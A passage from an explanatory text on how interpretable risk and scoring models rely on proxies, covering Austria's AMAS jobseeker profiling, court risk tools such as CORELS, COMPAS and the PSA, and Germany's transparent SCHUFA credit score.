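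The old tree could have helped the court decide where to run the shuttle. If the court had only 100 places and gave them to outer residents at random, about 80 would go to people without transport, preventing about 24 missed hearings. The same places in the inner district would prevent about 6. But in the first city, people miss hearings because of on-call work, so a shuttle in the outer districts would prevent none, even though the rule list also points there. A proxy can show where to send help if it stands in for the problem that the help solves, but the court cannot learn from the rule whether it does.

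### Austria's plan for its jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to use a predictive model when deciding how much help to offer unemployed people. A research company, Synthesis Forschung, developed the model, called AMAS (Labour Market Chances Assistance System). Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, list its thirteen characteristics:

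- **Personal:** gender, age, nationality, education, health restrictions and childcare responsibilities.
- **Work history:** occupation, days in employment, number of unemployment spells, length of those spells and earlier participation in AMS programmes.
- **Current situation:** time unemployed so far and type of region.

Most of these variables had only two or three possible values. Occupation, for example, was either production or services. The type of region had five. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, explain that the values were based on how many people registered as unemployed in an area compared with how many found work. They warn that the type of region could become a proxy for a region's history of disadvantage, and so for ethnic minorities who live there.

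AMAS grouped past jobseekers who had the same combination of characteristics and calculated what share of them had found work. It then used that share as the probability that a current jobseeker with the same combination would find work. Anyone could follow such a calculation, but there were 96 versions of it for different forecasts, kinds of record and lengths of unemployment. *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reports that the AMS had published only two of them.

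The AMS used the probabilities to divide people into three groups:

- **High prospects:** at least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work in the next seven months.
- **Low prospects:** less than a 25% chance of six months' unsubsidised work in the next two years.
- **Medium prospects:** everyone else, apart from some special rules for young people and people with a job offer.

The AMS expected the high group to find work without much help. It believed that expensive programmes did little for the low group, which it planned to send to cheaper outside counselling. The medium group would receive the most support. Advisers kept the final decision, and the AMS described the model's rating as a "second opinion" in its training slides (2020). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures,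 but not to expensive specialised training.

This plan was unusual. Eppel and colleagues note that other countries have mostly used such predictions to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early, so that they can get help.

Accurate predictions would not have been enough to justify the plan. The AMS also needed to know how much a programme would change each group's chances:

effect = P(work | do(programme)) − P(work | do(no programme))

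AMAS did not estimate how much support would improve a person's chance of work. In practice, the AMS treated low prospects as a proxy for a small benefit from support, but someone whose chance rises from 20% to 40% gains more than someone whose chance rises from 60% to 65%. This problem would have remained even if all thirteen characteristics had been real causes of unemployment.

### Which group the programmes helped more

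Eppel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) tested the AMS's assumption on people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, when the AMS was not yet using AMAS to allocate support. The model therefore could not have influenced who took part in a programme. The researchers did not have the AMS's own ratings, so they rebuilt the model with similar characteristics. Their version placed 27.8% of the unemployed in the low group, 58.8% in the medium group and 13.3% in the high group.

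They then studied four types of programme:

- training that the AMS bought from outside providers;
- subsidies for courses that jobseekers chose themselves;
- temporary jobs in public or non-profit organisations;
- wage subsidies for private employers who hired jobseekers.

They matched each participant with up to four people who did not join the programme that month but had been unemployed for a similar time and were about equally likely to join. The table shows the percentage of participants in unsubsidised work three years later minus the percentage of their matches, in percentage points. Its last column uses these figures to estimate the result of moving 1,000 places from the low group to the medium group.

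| Programme | Effect, medium group | Effect, low group | Change in people in work after moving 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside training | +4.5 | +2.3 | +22 |
| Course subsidies | +5.7 | +6.5 | −8 |
| Temporary public or non-profit jobs | +4.4 | +5.6 | −12 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar unemployed people | +18.3 | +23.9 | −56 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found unsubsidised jobs | +1.0 | 0.0 | +10 |

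The table has two rows for wage subsidies because some employers would have hired the same person without one. The first row shows the effect if no employers would have done so, and the second shows it if all would have. Earlier research by the same institute estimated that about half would have. Midway between the two rows, the effect is about 10 points for the medium group and 12 for the low group. Eppel and colleagues argue that the low group's real advantage is probably larger, because employers are more likely to hire people with better prospects even without a subsidy.

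The evidence against the AMS's plan is strongest for wage subsidies. For temporary jobs, the difference of 1.2 points between the groups could be due to chance, given the margins of error. The low group's gain looks much larger in relative terms (30% against 11%), mainly because fewer of its members would have found work otherwise. When places are limited, the number of additional people in work seems a better guide than the relative gain.

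One exception is outside training, which was the largest of the four programmes. Eppel and colleagues accept that moving training places to the medium group might have brought some gains. But almost three-quarters of the people in training already came from that group, which limited how many places the AMS could move.

The estimates also depend on matching people who were alike in every way that mattered. The researchers had 15 years of detailed employment histories, but advisers may have chosen participants for qualities that the records missed, such as motivation. The researchers' groups would not have been exactly the same as the AMS's, because they used cut-offs of 55% and 30% to make their groups similar in size and composition. The people who would have received the moved places might also have benefited less than those who had taken part.

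Even so, the study does not support the idea that help generally does less for people with poor prospects. Effects also varied a good deal within each group. Eppel and colleagues suggest assigning people to programmes by predicted effect, and cite a Swiss study by Lechner and Smith (2007) in which this would have worked better than advisers' choices. The advisers' choices led to about the same employment rate as random assignment.

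### The negative weight for women

Most of the public argument about AMAS concerned discrimination. The contractor's published description of the method, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), included an example logistic regression with a weight of −0.14 for being a woman. Care responsibilities also lowered the score, but only for women. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended this by saying that care responsibilities had hardly any effect on men's prospects in the data.

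The weight of −0.14 is modest. If a man had a 66% chance of finding work, a woman with otherwise identical data would have a chance of about 63%. She would move from the high group to the medium group and could receive more support. Near the cutoff for the low group, the same weight would be harmful. A man with a 26% chance would be in the medium group, while a woman with otherwise identical data would have a chance of about 23% and be in the low group. The weight alone therefore does not show whether the system would have helped or harmed women overall.

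The AMS argued that the model simply reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market, but a realistic prediction does not show why women find work less often. Employers may discriminate against them, or they may work in occupations with fewer openings, which the model cannot capture by distinguishing only between production and services. Allhutter and colleagues point out that the law allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but AMAS did not use any. The model may therefore have used gender as a proxy for employers' behaviour, which giving women less support would not change.

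Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril she thought the system was likely to breach the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women. She added that advisers' power to overrule the system would be no defence. Kopf replied that the AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in the low group. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the AMS had cited a policy of equal funding as a protection, but that policy had ended by 2020.

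A later study, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* by Achterhold, Muehlboeck and colleagues, suggests a different problem. It found that the model would misclassify more than 30% of jobseekers in their test. The model tended to overestimate women's chances and wrongly place them in the high group, so they would have lost support.

Allhutter and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If the AMS gave less help to people with low ratings, fewer of them might find work, and the next year's data would seem to confirm the ratings. The decision could therefore help to make the prediction come true, unlike the court's shuttle, which made a correct prediction false.

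### What the Austrian court decided

The AMS planned to introduce AMAS throughout Austria in early 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020, partly because it considered the ratings automated decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, but Austria's highest administrative court overturned that judgment in 2023, and the case had to be heard again (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

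On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. As PPC Land reports, the court found that advisers had real control over the rating. They interviewed each jobseeker first and were trained to consider things the model ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing. They could correct a rating, and the program could not then change it back. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

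The dispute concerned data protection, so the AMS's victory does not show that the weights for women complied with equality law or that the plan would have put more people in work. Advisers could not have fixed the plan by correcting ratings. Even if an adviser correctly judged that a jobseeker's prospects were low because of debts, the plan would still have directed that person to cheaper support without any evidence that a wage subsidy would help less.

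The ruling also came too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all its work on AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost most of the €2.5 million or so it had invested. Kopf said the AMS would not revive it and would probably use AI today instead of the old regressions. AI might predict more accurately who will find work, but the AMS would still need separate evidence about whom each programme helps.

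### Advice that changes only the score

Proxies can also mislead people who want to improve their own score. Developers often offer them a counterfactual explanation like the one about Tom's office plant. Such an explanation starts with the prediction someone wants and looks for a change in the data that would produce it. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, contrast this with the work of researchers who study causes, who choose a change and estimate the outcome it would produce. Shmueli and colleagues warn, citing Karimi and colleagues (2022), that counterfactual explanations rely on correlations and may therefore recommend changes that have no effect on the real outcome.

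The court's tree would produce this kind of advice. Suppose an outer resident without transport learns from it, before the shuttle exists, that she would have had a lower score if she lived in the inner district. The table compares following this advice with solving her actual problem.

| What she does | Tree's estimate | Her real chance of missing the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the inner district, still without transport | 34% → 16% | 40% → 40% |
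| Stays where she is and arranges a dependable lift | 34% → 34% | 40% → 10% |

If she moves because she wants to become more reliable, she pays a higher rent and remains just as likely to miss court. The move also makes the tree less accurate about her, as its estimate of her risk goes from 6 points too low to 24 points too low. If she arranges a lift, the tree's estimate doesn't change.

The explanation still has some value. It correctly shows her how to change the score, which may matter most to her if a high score means stricter conditions. She can also use it to notice that the court has the wrong address for her, or to object to the court's use of addresses.

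Someone who only wants a lower score can give the court a cousin's address in the inner district instead of moving. If 100 of the 400 outer residents without transport did this, the rate of missed hearings would fall from 34% to 32.5% among people with outer addresses and rise from 16% to 20% among people with inner addresses. The gap between the districts would shrink from 18 points to 12.5, even though no one's attendance had changed. Outer residents who gave their real addresses would keep their high scores.

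DUO's rule created a similar incentive, because it gave much lower scores to students registered far from their parents. A student who secretly lived at home could have lowered her score by registering at the address of a friend who lived far away, but one who really rented a room near her parents could have lowered hers honestly only by moving farther from them, and perhaps from her college.

Keeping a rule secret makes it harder to game, but also prevents people from checking or challenging it. If the rule uses a cause of the outcome instead of a proxy, people who act to improve their score can also improve the outcome. For example, if the court scored defendants on transport, they would have a reason to arrange a lift, which would make them more likely to attend court. They would also have a reason to claim a lift they did not have, so the court would need to check some answers.

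## What judges can and cannot take from an interpretable risk model

Judges use risk models to help decide whether to hold someone before trial, how long a sentence should be, and which conditions or treatment to order. A prediction may be enough for one of these decisions but of little use for another.

### Reading a re-arrest list

The CORELS list that predicts re-arrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS is short enough to read during a hearing. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print it in full. In plain words:

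1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records kept back for testing, lists built this way were right about 66.5% of people, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

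A judge can apply the list without a computer. A man of 19 with no record meets the first rule, so the list predicts an arrest. A man of 30 with three prior offences reaches the last line, so the list predicts no arrest. The judge can also see that the predictions change oddly with age. For a woman with three prior offences, the list predicts no arrest at 20, an arrest from her 21st birthday, and no arrest again from her 24th. A longer list could smooth out these jumps, but CORELS penalises every extra rule.

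The list doesn't give probabilities. CORELS assigns each rule the prediction that produced fewer errors among the past defendants the rule covered. "Predict an arrest" therefore means only that police arrested at least half of those people within two years, which could be 51% or 90%. This method also counts a false alarm and a missed arrest equally, whereas a judge may think it much worse to jail someone needlessly. Angelino and colleagues warn against making policy with their lists, partly because the lists are not causal and don't account for some errors being worse than others.

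### What the variables may stand in for

The outcome the list predicts is also a proxy. Angelino and colleagues say the list predicts "recidivism", which a judge might take to mean new crimes, while Rudin prints the same list with the word "arrest". "Arrest" is more accurate, because the police never learn of many crimes and arrest some people who have committed none.

Suppose two men of 30 have each committed eight minor offences. Police in the first man's district recorded half of his, and police in the second man's district recorded a quarter. The first man has four offences on record, so the list predicts an arrest. The second has two, so it does not. If both men behave the same way from then on, the first is also more likely to be caught again, because his district is policed more intensively. The list would therefore look accurate when tested on new arrests, even though the first man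 is no more dangerous than the second.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) place more confidence in studies that predict missed hearings, because missed hearings depend less on police resources.

A long record may also reflect addiction, habit or the effects of earlier punishment. Prison can weaken family ties and cause people to lose their jobs, so another prison sentence could make them more likely to reoffend.

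Age may be a proxy for immaturity, unsettled work or time spent in places where police stop people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a rule about age can affect the two groups differently even if it doesn't use race. Sex may be a proxy for differences in behaviour or in how police treat men and women. But a model that leaves out sex can overestimate women's risk because it treats them like men.

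Rudin describes sex as optional in such models, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) includes a re-arrest tree without it. The tree splits first on whether someone has more than three prior crimes, then on whether they are under 26. For people under 26 with three or fewer prior crimes, it then uses the number of prior crimes and any juvenile record. The 19-year-old with no adult record would therefore find his juvenile history among the reasons for the tree's prediction and his sex among the reasons for the list's. Neither model shows which of these factors, if either, influences what he will do next.

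### Detention before trial

The case for relying on prediction alone is strongest before trial. If a judge can only release a defendant or hold her in jail, it does not matter why she would miss her hearing, because jail prevents that whatever the reason. The judge only needs to know how likely she is to miss it if released. By this argument, a proxy is as useful as a cause if it predicts as well.

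Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that tested how well judges predict flight or re-arrest, the only risks they could legally consider. The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees, too large to read, and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions.

Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore look at defendants released by lenient judges to roughly estimate how similar people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

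Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. It could also have reduced racial disparities, and none of these gains required knowing why defendants missed hearings.

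Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction errors. Replacing those judges' decisions where they erred improved the results, but the benefit of replacing every human decision depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that even a bail decision is an intervention and not just a forecast. Jail prevents a missed hearing, but its effects continue after release. The paper cites research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased re-offending in the long run. Judges can also attach conditions to release, and a forecast of what someone will do without conditions does not show which ones would help.

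*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more precise for cash bail, which requires a defendant to deposit money before release. The paper sorts people by what would happen with cash bail and what would happen without it. Each invented group below contains 100 people.

| What would happen | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest with or without cash bail | 10 | 30 |
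| Arrest only without cash bail | 30 | 10 |
| Arrest only with cash bail | 0 | 10 |
| No arrest either way | 60 | 50 |
| **Total arrests without cash bail** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total arrests with cash bail** | **10** | **40** |

A perfect risk score would be 40% for both groups because it covers only what happens without bail. But bail would prevent 30 arrests in group A and, on balance, none in group B. The people in the third row might, for example, lose a job while trying to raise the money.

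Nobody can see which row a person belongs in, because a judge either imposes bail or does not. Imai and colleagues can still estimate averages by comparing similar people who received different decisions, provided their data include everything that influenced the judges. Their method is a way to evaluate decisions, not a score for courts to use.

Prediction is enough for a bail decision if the judge is choosing between release and jail and only the weeks before trial matter. Few bail decisions are that simple. The Utah judges whom Imai and colleagues studied could choose plain release, low bail, high bail or detention without bail.

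### Conditions and treatment

When setting conditions or ordering treatment, a judge needs to know what would change the outcome. Many risk tools now include "needs" such as unemployment or drug use, on the theory that addressing them will reduce re-offending. Barabas and colleagues object that developers usually choose these needs with the same statistical methods they use for prediction, so a need may be only a proxy for a cause of re-offending.

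Prins and Reich give an example in which intensive policing can lead both to more re-arrests and to resentment of the police, which some risk tools record as an antisocial attitude. The attitude then predicts re-arrest, but a course that changed it would not reduce arrests, because the policing would stay the same.

Barabas and colleagues regard interpretable re-arrest models as only a small improvement, because a judge still cannot learn from them how much a variable would have to change to reduce the risk. Like Lipton, they suggest using models to find possible causes and then testing these in experiments. In one such experiment in Philadelphia, low-risk offenders committed fewer new crimes under light supervision in the community than under intensive supervision by law enforcement, which a judge could not have learned from their risk scores alone.

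This approach is slow, and judges often can't wait for its results. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice programmes used randomised experiments. Some people also object to withholding help from a control group. But without any such evidence, a judge who orders treatment because of a variable in a risk model is guessing that the variable is a cause.

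### Length of sentence

Sentencing also involves blame, which depends on what someone has already done. In The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, the legal researcher Asli Bashir points out that Pennsylvania's sentencing scheme focuses primarily on retribution. A forecast of future crime does not show how much punishment a past crime deserves, even if every variable in it is a true cause.

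The same trait can also raise a defendant's predicted risk and reduce their blame. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for any man of 19, while many judges would consider his youth a reason for leniency. Prior offences may increase both risk and blame, but sentencing guidelines often already lengthen sentences for people with a prior record, so a judge who adds more time because of rule 3 may be punishing the same record twice.

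Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if Virginia judges had fully followed a sentencing risk tool, the largest change would have been higher relative incarceration rates for defendants under 23.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, tested how judges combine risk and blame. They gave 340 judges a written description of a man convicted of a drug offence and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. At random, the judges read about either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions also contained a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives these probabilities of jail or prison:

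| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges treated the poorer man more leniently than the richer one when they had no risk assessment, but more harshly when they had one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the judges saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, but saw it as a sign of future crime when the assessment drew their attention to risk.

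If so, the judges used a proxy of their own. The risk information was the same for both men, so removing income or education from the tool would not have prevented the difference. However, the experiment didn't measure the judges' reasoning directly. Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or prison would have been reasonable, and they warn that the effect may be smaller in real courtrooms, where judges see much more information and meet the defendant.

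### Pennsylvania's use of county

Pennsylvania considered using where a defendant lives as a factor in sentencing. In 2010 a state law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk tool. Prison Legal News describes an early version with a maximum score of 13 points. A long criminal record added up to four points, being male added one, and living in an urban county added another.

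Bashir explains why the county was controversial. Black Pennsylvanians are much more likely than white residents to live in Philadelphia or in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Both have many police officers, while many rural counties rely on the state police, who do not enforce local ordinances. The extra point may therefore have reflected the number of police in a county as much as the amount of crime.

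The commission removed the county because of concerns about racial bias. It also changed the outcome from re-arrest to reconviction. The second change should exclude many arrests of people who had done nothing wrong, but convictions still depend on whom the police arrest.

The effect of removing the county on accuracy is harder to determine. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing lists a 2015 study of the effect of removing age, gender and county together, but the final tool kept age and gender. *Coin Toss* (Vogt, 2020) reports that the commission's director said the final version would be right about 66% of the time, and that such tools generally achieve between 60% and 70%. The tool can thus reach ordinary accuracy without the county. Measuring the county's contribution would require scoring the same people with and without it, using the same outcome.

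The tool took effect in July 2020. It uses age, gender, prior convictions, the type of current offence and any juvenile record to give a score from 0 to 18. Being under 21 adds five points, while being over 49 adds none. Anyone can read the points table, but judges do not see the score. The commission's director told WITF (2019) that advocates feared risk labels would influence sentences too much. If the tool rates a defendant as low or high risk, the judge sees only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion to request a fuller report. The judge cannot tell from the form which of the two ratings the defendant received.

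Even when a proxy such as location is removed from one model, it may still affect the judge's decision through the fuller report. County probation offices prepare these reports and use various risk tools of their own. The AI Now Institute (2019) noted that Philadelphia's probation tool reportedly used zip codes, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described that tool as a black box.

### Judges who ignored the tool

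For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the new tool. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they asked for a fuller report. Several did not know where to find its recommendation. One judge phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used such a tool.

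Judges most often said they did not find it useful. They already had habits about when to order reports, and nearly half did not find the reports themselves helpful. Roughly half also worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity. Two objected to using age because police are more likely to stop members of minorities when they are young.

More than half of the judges wanted different information. Some wanted to see the calculation, and some wanted to know how different sentences affect re-offending. The effect of a sentence is a causal question, which the points table could not have answered even if judges had seen it.

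Pruss approached 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their lack of use more striking. The commission's own analysis also found that the tool had not changed how often judges ordered reports.

### Trials in real courts

Judges elsewhere do see the reasons for a score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use before trial, is a points table based on age and eight facts about criminal history. Its report lists the value of each input along with the scores. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

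*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the PSA in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it. The PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following its recommendations automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it.

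Ben-Michael and colleagues judged decisions only as predictions, counting cash bail as correct if the person would otherwise have missed a hearing or committed a new offence, whether or not bail would have prevented it. The trial therefore shows that the PSA did little to help the judge predict these outcomes, without establishing whether bail prevented them.

Imai and colleagues used a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there made their first decision from documents alone. They imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. The tool may have made them somewhat more lenient, but they still often departed from it.

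Judges who override a tool may improve on it or replace its proxies with worse ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) of 62 judges, some of whom predicted misconduct better than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of misconduct. A judge may therefore still rely on location even when a model leaves it out.

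Judges' own reasoning can also be simpler than they think. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Nobody writes such a rule down, so defendants cannot check it as they could the CORELS list.

### Group data and the Loomis case

The best-known American ruling on these tools is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis made three objections:

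- He could not check the scores, because the company kept the calculation secret.
- The scores described groups of people and not him, so his sentence was not an individual one.
- COMPAS took account of his sex.

The court upheld the sentence. It accepted the use of sex in the scores because including it made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing. It reasoned that a sentence can still be individual when the score is based on group data, if the judge considers other information and is free to disagree with the score. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores must carry warnings, including that the calculation is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.

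The secrecy of COMPAS was a separate problem from its use of group data and possible proxies. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. Publication would have answered Loomis's first objection but not the other two. The CORELS list is public, but a 19-year-old man could still object that it judges him by his sex and by what other young men did.

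Other courts have not settled whether using a risk tool at sentencing violates due process. The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide the question in *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise*, both in 2018, because the defendants had not raised it in the trial court. *Pennsylvania's Proposed, Questionably Constitutional, Risk Assessment Instrument* raises constitutional doubts about a tool whose factors were public.

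The Congressional Research Service's *Risk and Needs Assessment in the Criminal Justice System* (2015) also lists, among the main criticisms of such tools, that they judge individuals by group rates. Taken literally, this objection would rule out almost any forecast, since a judge who expects trouble because of someone's record also relies on what people with such records usually do. The objection is stronger when the model groups people by a proxy for a cause that the court could check directly. An outer resident with a reliable car can fairly complain that the court judged her by her neighbours' lack of transport when it could have found out whether she had a car.

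### Questions for the model and for others

With the CORELS list in front of them, a judge can answer several questions without an expert:

- **Are the facts right?** The judge can check the date of birth and the number of prior offences.
- **Would a correction matter?** For a man of 30, reducing the count from four offences to three changes the prediction. Reducing it from seven to five does not.
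- **What did the model leave out?** The list ignores the current charge, how long ago the earlier offences took place, and whether the defendant has since found work or stopped using drugs.
- **Has the same fact already counted?** The judge can see whether the sentencing guidelines have already added time for the prior offences.

Other questions need evidence from outside the model:

| Question | Evidence that could help |
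|---|---|
| How often does someone in this group face re-arrest here? | Recent local records, with results for each rule |
| Does arrest reflect offending or policing? | Surveys of victims and data on where police patrol |
| What does a prior offence or an address stand in for? | Interviews, better records and studies of causes |
| Would bail, supervision or treatment change the outcome? | Randomised trials or careful comparisons of similar people |
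| Does the tool change how judges treat different groups? | Trials in which only some judges or cases receive the score |

Courts can most easily get evidence on the first of these. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) compared the tool's scores with outcomes in one Illinois county, using assessments from January 2016 to January 2020, and found moderate evidence that the scores were valid there. Such a study should also check whether the predicted rates match the actual rates in each group. In research on 7,350 federal offenders, summarised by Palo Alto University, the association between another tool's scores and future arrests was about equally strong in every age group, but the tool overestimated re-offending among older people and underestimated it among younger people.

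## Credit scores and the duty to give reasons

Credit agencies score far more people than courts do. SCHUFA, the leading agency in Germany, stores data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Banks, phone companies and online shops use its scores to judge whether a customer will pay. In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a points table that lets people add up their own scores. Much of the law on explaining automated decisions has come from disputes about credit.

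### Twelve criteria and a house move

SCHUFA's new credit score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. The earlier score used around 100 criteria, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. SCHUFA calls the new version the world's first completely transparent credit score.

One criterion is how long someone has lived at their current address, which is worth up to 94 points according to SCHUFA's page on it. People get no points until the seventh month, when they get six. The number rises each year to 63 in the tenth year, then to 75 after 15 years and 94 after 20.

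Suppose an engineer called Jana has rented the same flat for twelve years and has never missed a payment. She is paying off a car loan she took out two years ago, and she recently opened a flexible credit line. She then moves to another city for a job that pays a third more. The table shows her points, using the ranges that Expatica, a website for people moving abroad, lists for all twelve criteria.

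| Criterion | Possible points | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank account | 0–69 | 69 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 63 | 0 |
| Age of newest flexible credit line | 0–36 | 0 | 0 |
| Enquiries about bank accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | 117 | 117 |
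| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | 99 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining loan term | 0–61 | 61 | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | **820** | **757** |

Scores of 776 and above count as "outstanding" and scores from 709 to 775 as "good", so the move takes Jana from "outstanding" to "good". Her score could easily fall further. If she needs a new phone contract and buys furniture on account, and four companies outside banking check her credit, she loses another 99 points and is left with 658, which is only "acceptable".

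Her higher salary makes no difference, because the score is not based on income or employment. If a neighbour with the same record stayed in his flat and lost his job, he would keep all 820 points until he missed a payment or applied for credit.

Jana can work out that she lost exactly 63 points because she moved. This explanation is faithful to the model, and more complete than most people in the earlier examples had. But it does not show why a recent move would make anyone less likely to pay.

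### What time at an address may stand in for

SCHUFA's page gives only a statistical reason: people who have lived somewhere for a short time have payment difficulties more often. It does not state how much more often, or why.

Short stays at an address could be linked to payment difficulties for several reasons. People move after a divorce or after losing a job, and either can leave them short of money. Some move because they could not pay the rent, in which case payment difficulties caused the short stay. Young people move often and tend to have small savings. A move may also cause missed payments, since moving is expensive and bills can go to the old address. Only this last explanation might apply to Jana's move, and the effect should fade within months, but she needs ten years to get her 63 points back.

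Recent immigrants necessarily have short stays too, so the criterion could put people of foreign origin at a disadvantage even though the score does not use ethnicity. Distance from the parents' home had this effect in the Dutch student grant checks. Finding out whether the same happens here would require comparing scores by origin.

SCHUFA does give a reason for some other criteria. On its page about property loans, it explains that people with a mortgage default less often because banks check them thoroughly and usually lend to people with stable finances. This explanation is more informative, but it describes a proxy. The mortgage earns 55 points because a bank has already judged the borrower reliable, and the debt itself doesn't make the borrower more likely to pay other bills. If the bank relied partly on a good SCHUFA score when it approved the mortgage, that earlier score also helped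 raise the current one.

### Complaints from people who knew the rule

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new score between March and May 2026. Some of the complainants in its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), knew which criteria had counted against them and still thought the result unjustified. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another lost points for regularly switching to cheaper providers. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated normal facts about being young, such as a short history of contracts and addresses, as signs of risk.

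Others could not tell how SCHUFA had arrived at their score. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695 and felt that it had harmed him. One customer wanted to correct the age of an address, but SCHUFA required an official certificate that he had to pay for. Several people felt they had to plan their contracts around the score, which illustrates the problem of advice that improves a prediction without improving the outcome.

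Advisers selected these striking cases, and vzbv states that they do not show how common such problems are. They also do not show that the criteria predict badly. A 22-year-old may pay every bill on time and still belong to a group that defaults more often than average, and neither he nor the federation had figures on defaults. The complaints do show that a fully published score can still be what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive.

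SCHUFA has a good answer to some of the criticism. Many people complained that their score had suddenly dropped, but SCHUFA explains that companies never received the old "basic score" they were comparing it with, and that the weights have changed. It also argues that no single piece of information decides the score, because only the twelve criteria together make it meaningful. This is true for Jana, whose score would still be good after the move alone. But it doesn't answer the question about the flat, because SCHUFA still needs a reason to include each criterion in the sum.

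### Scores the customer does not see

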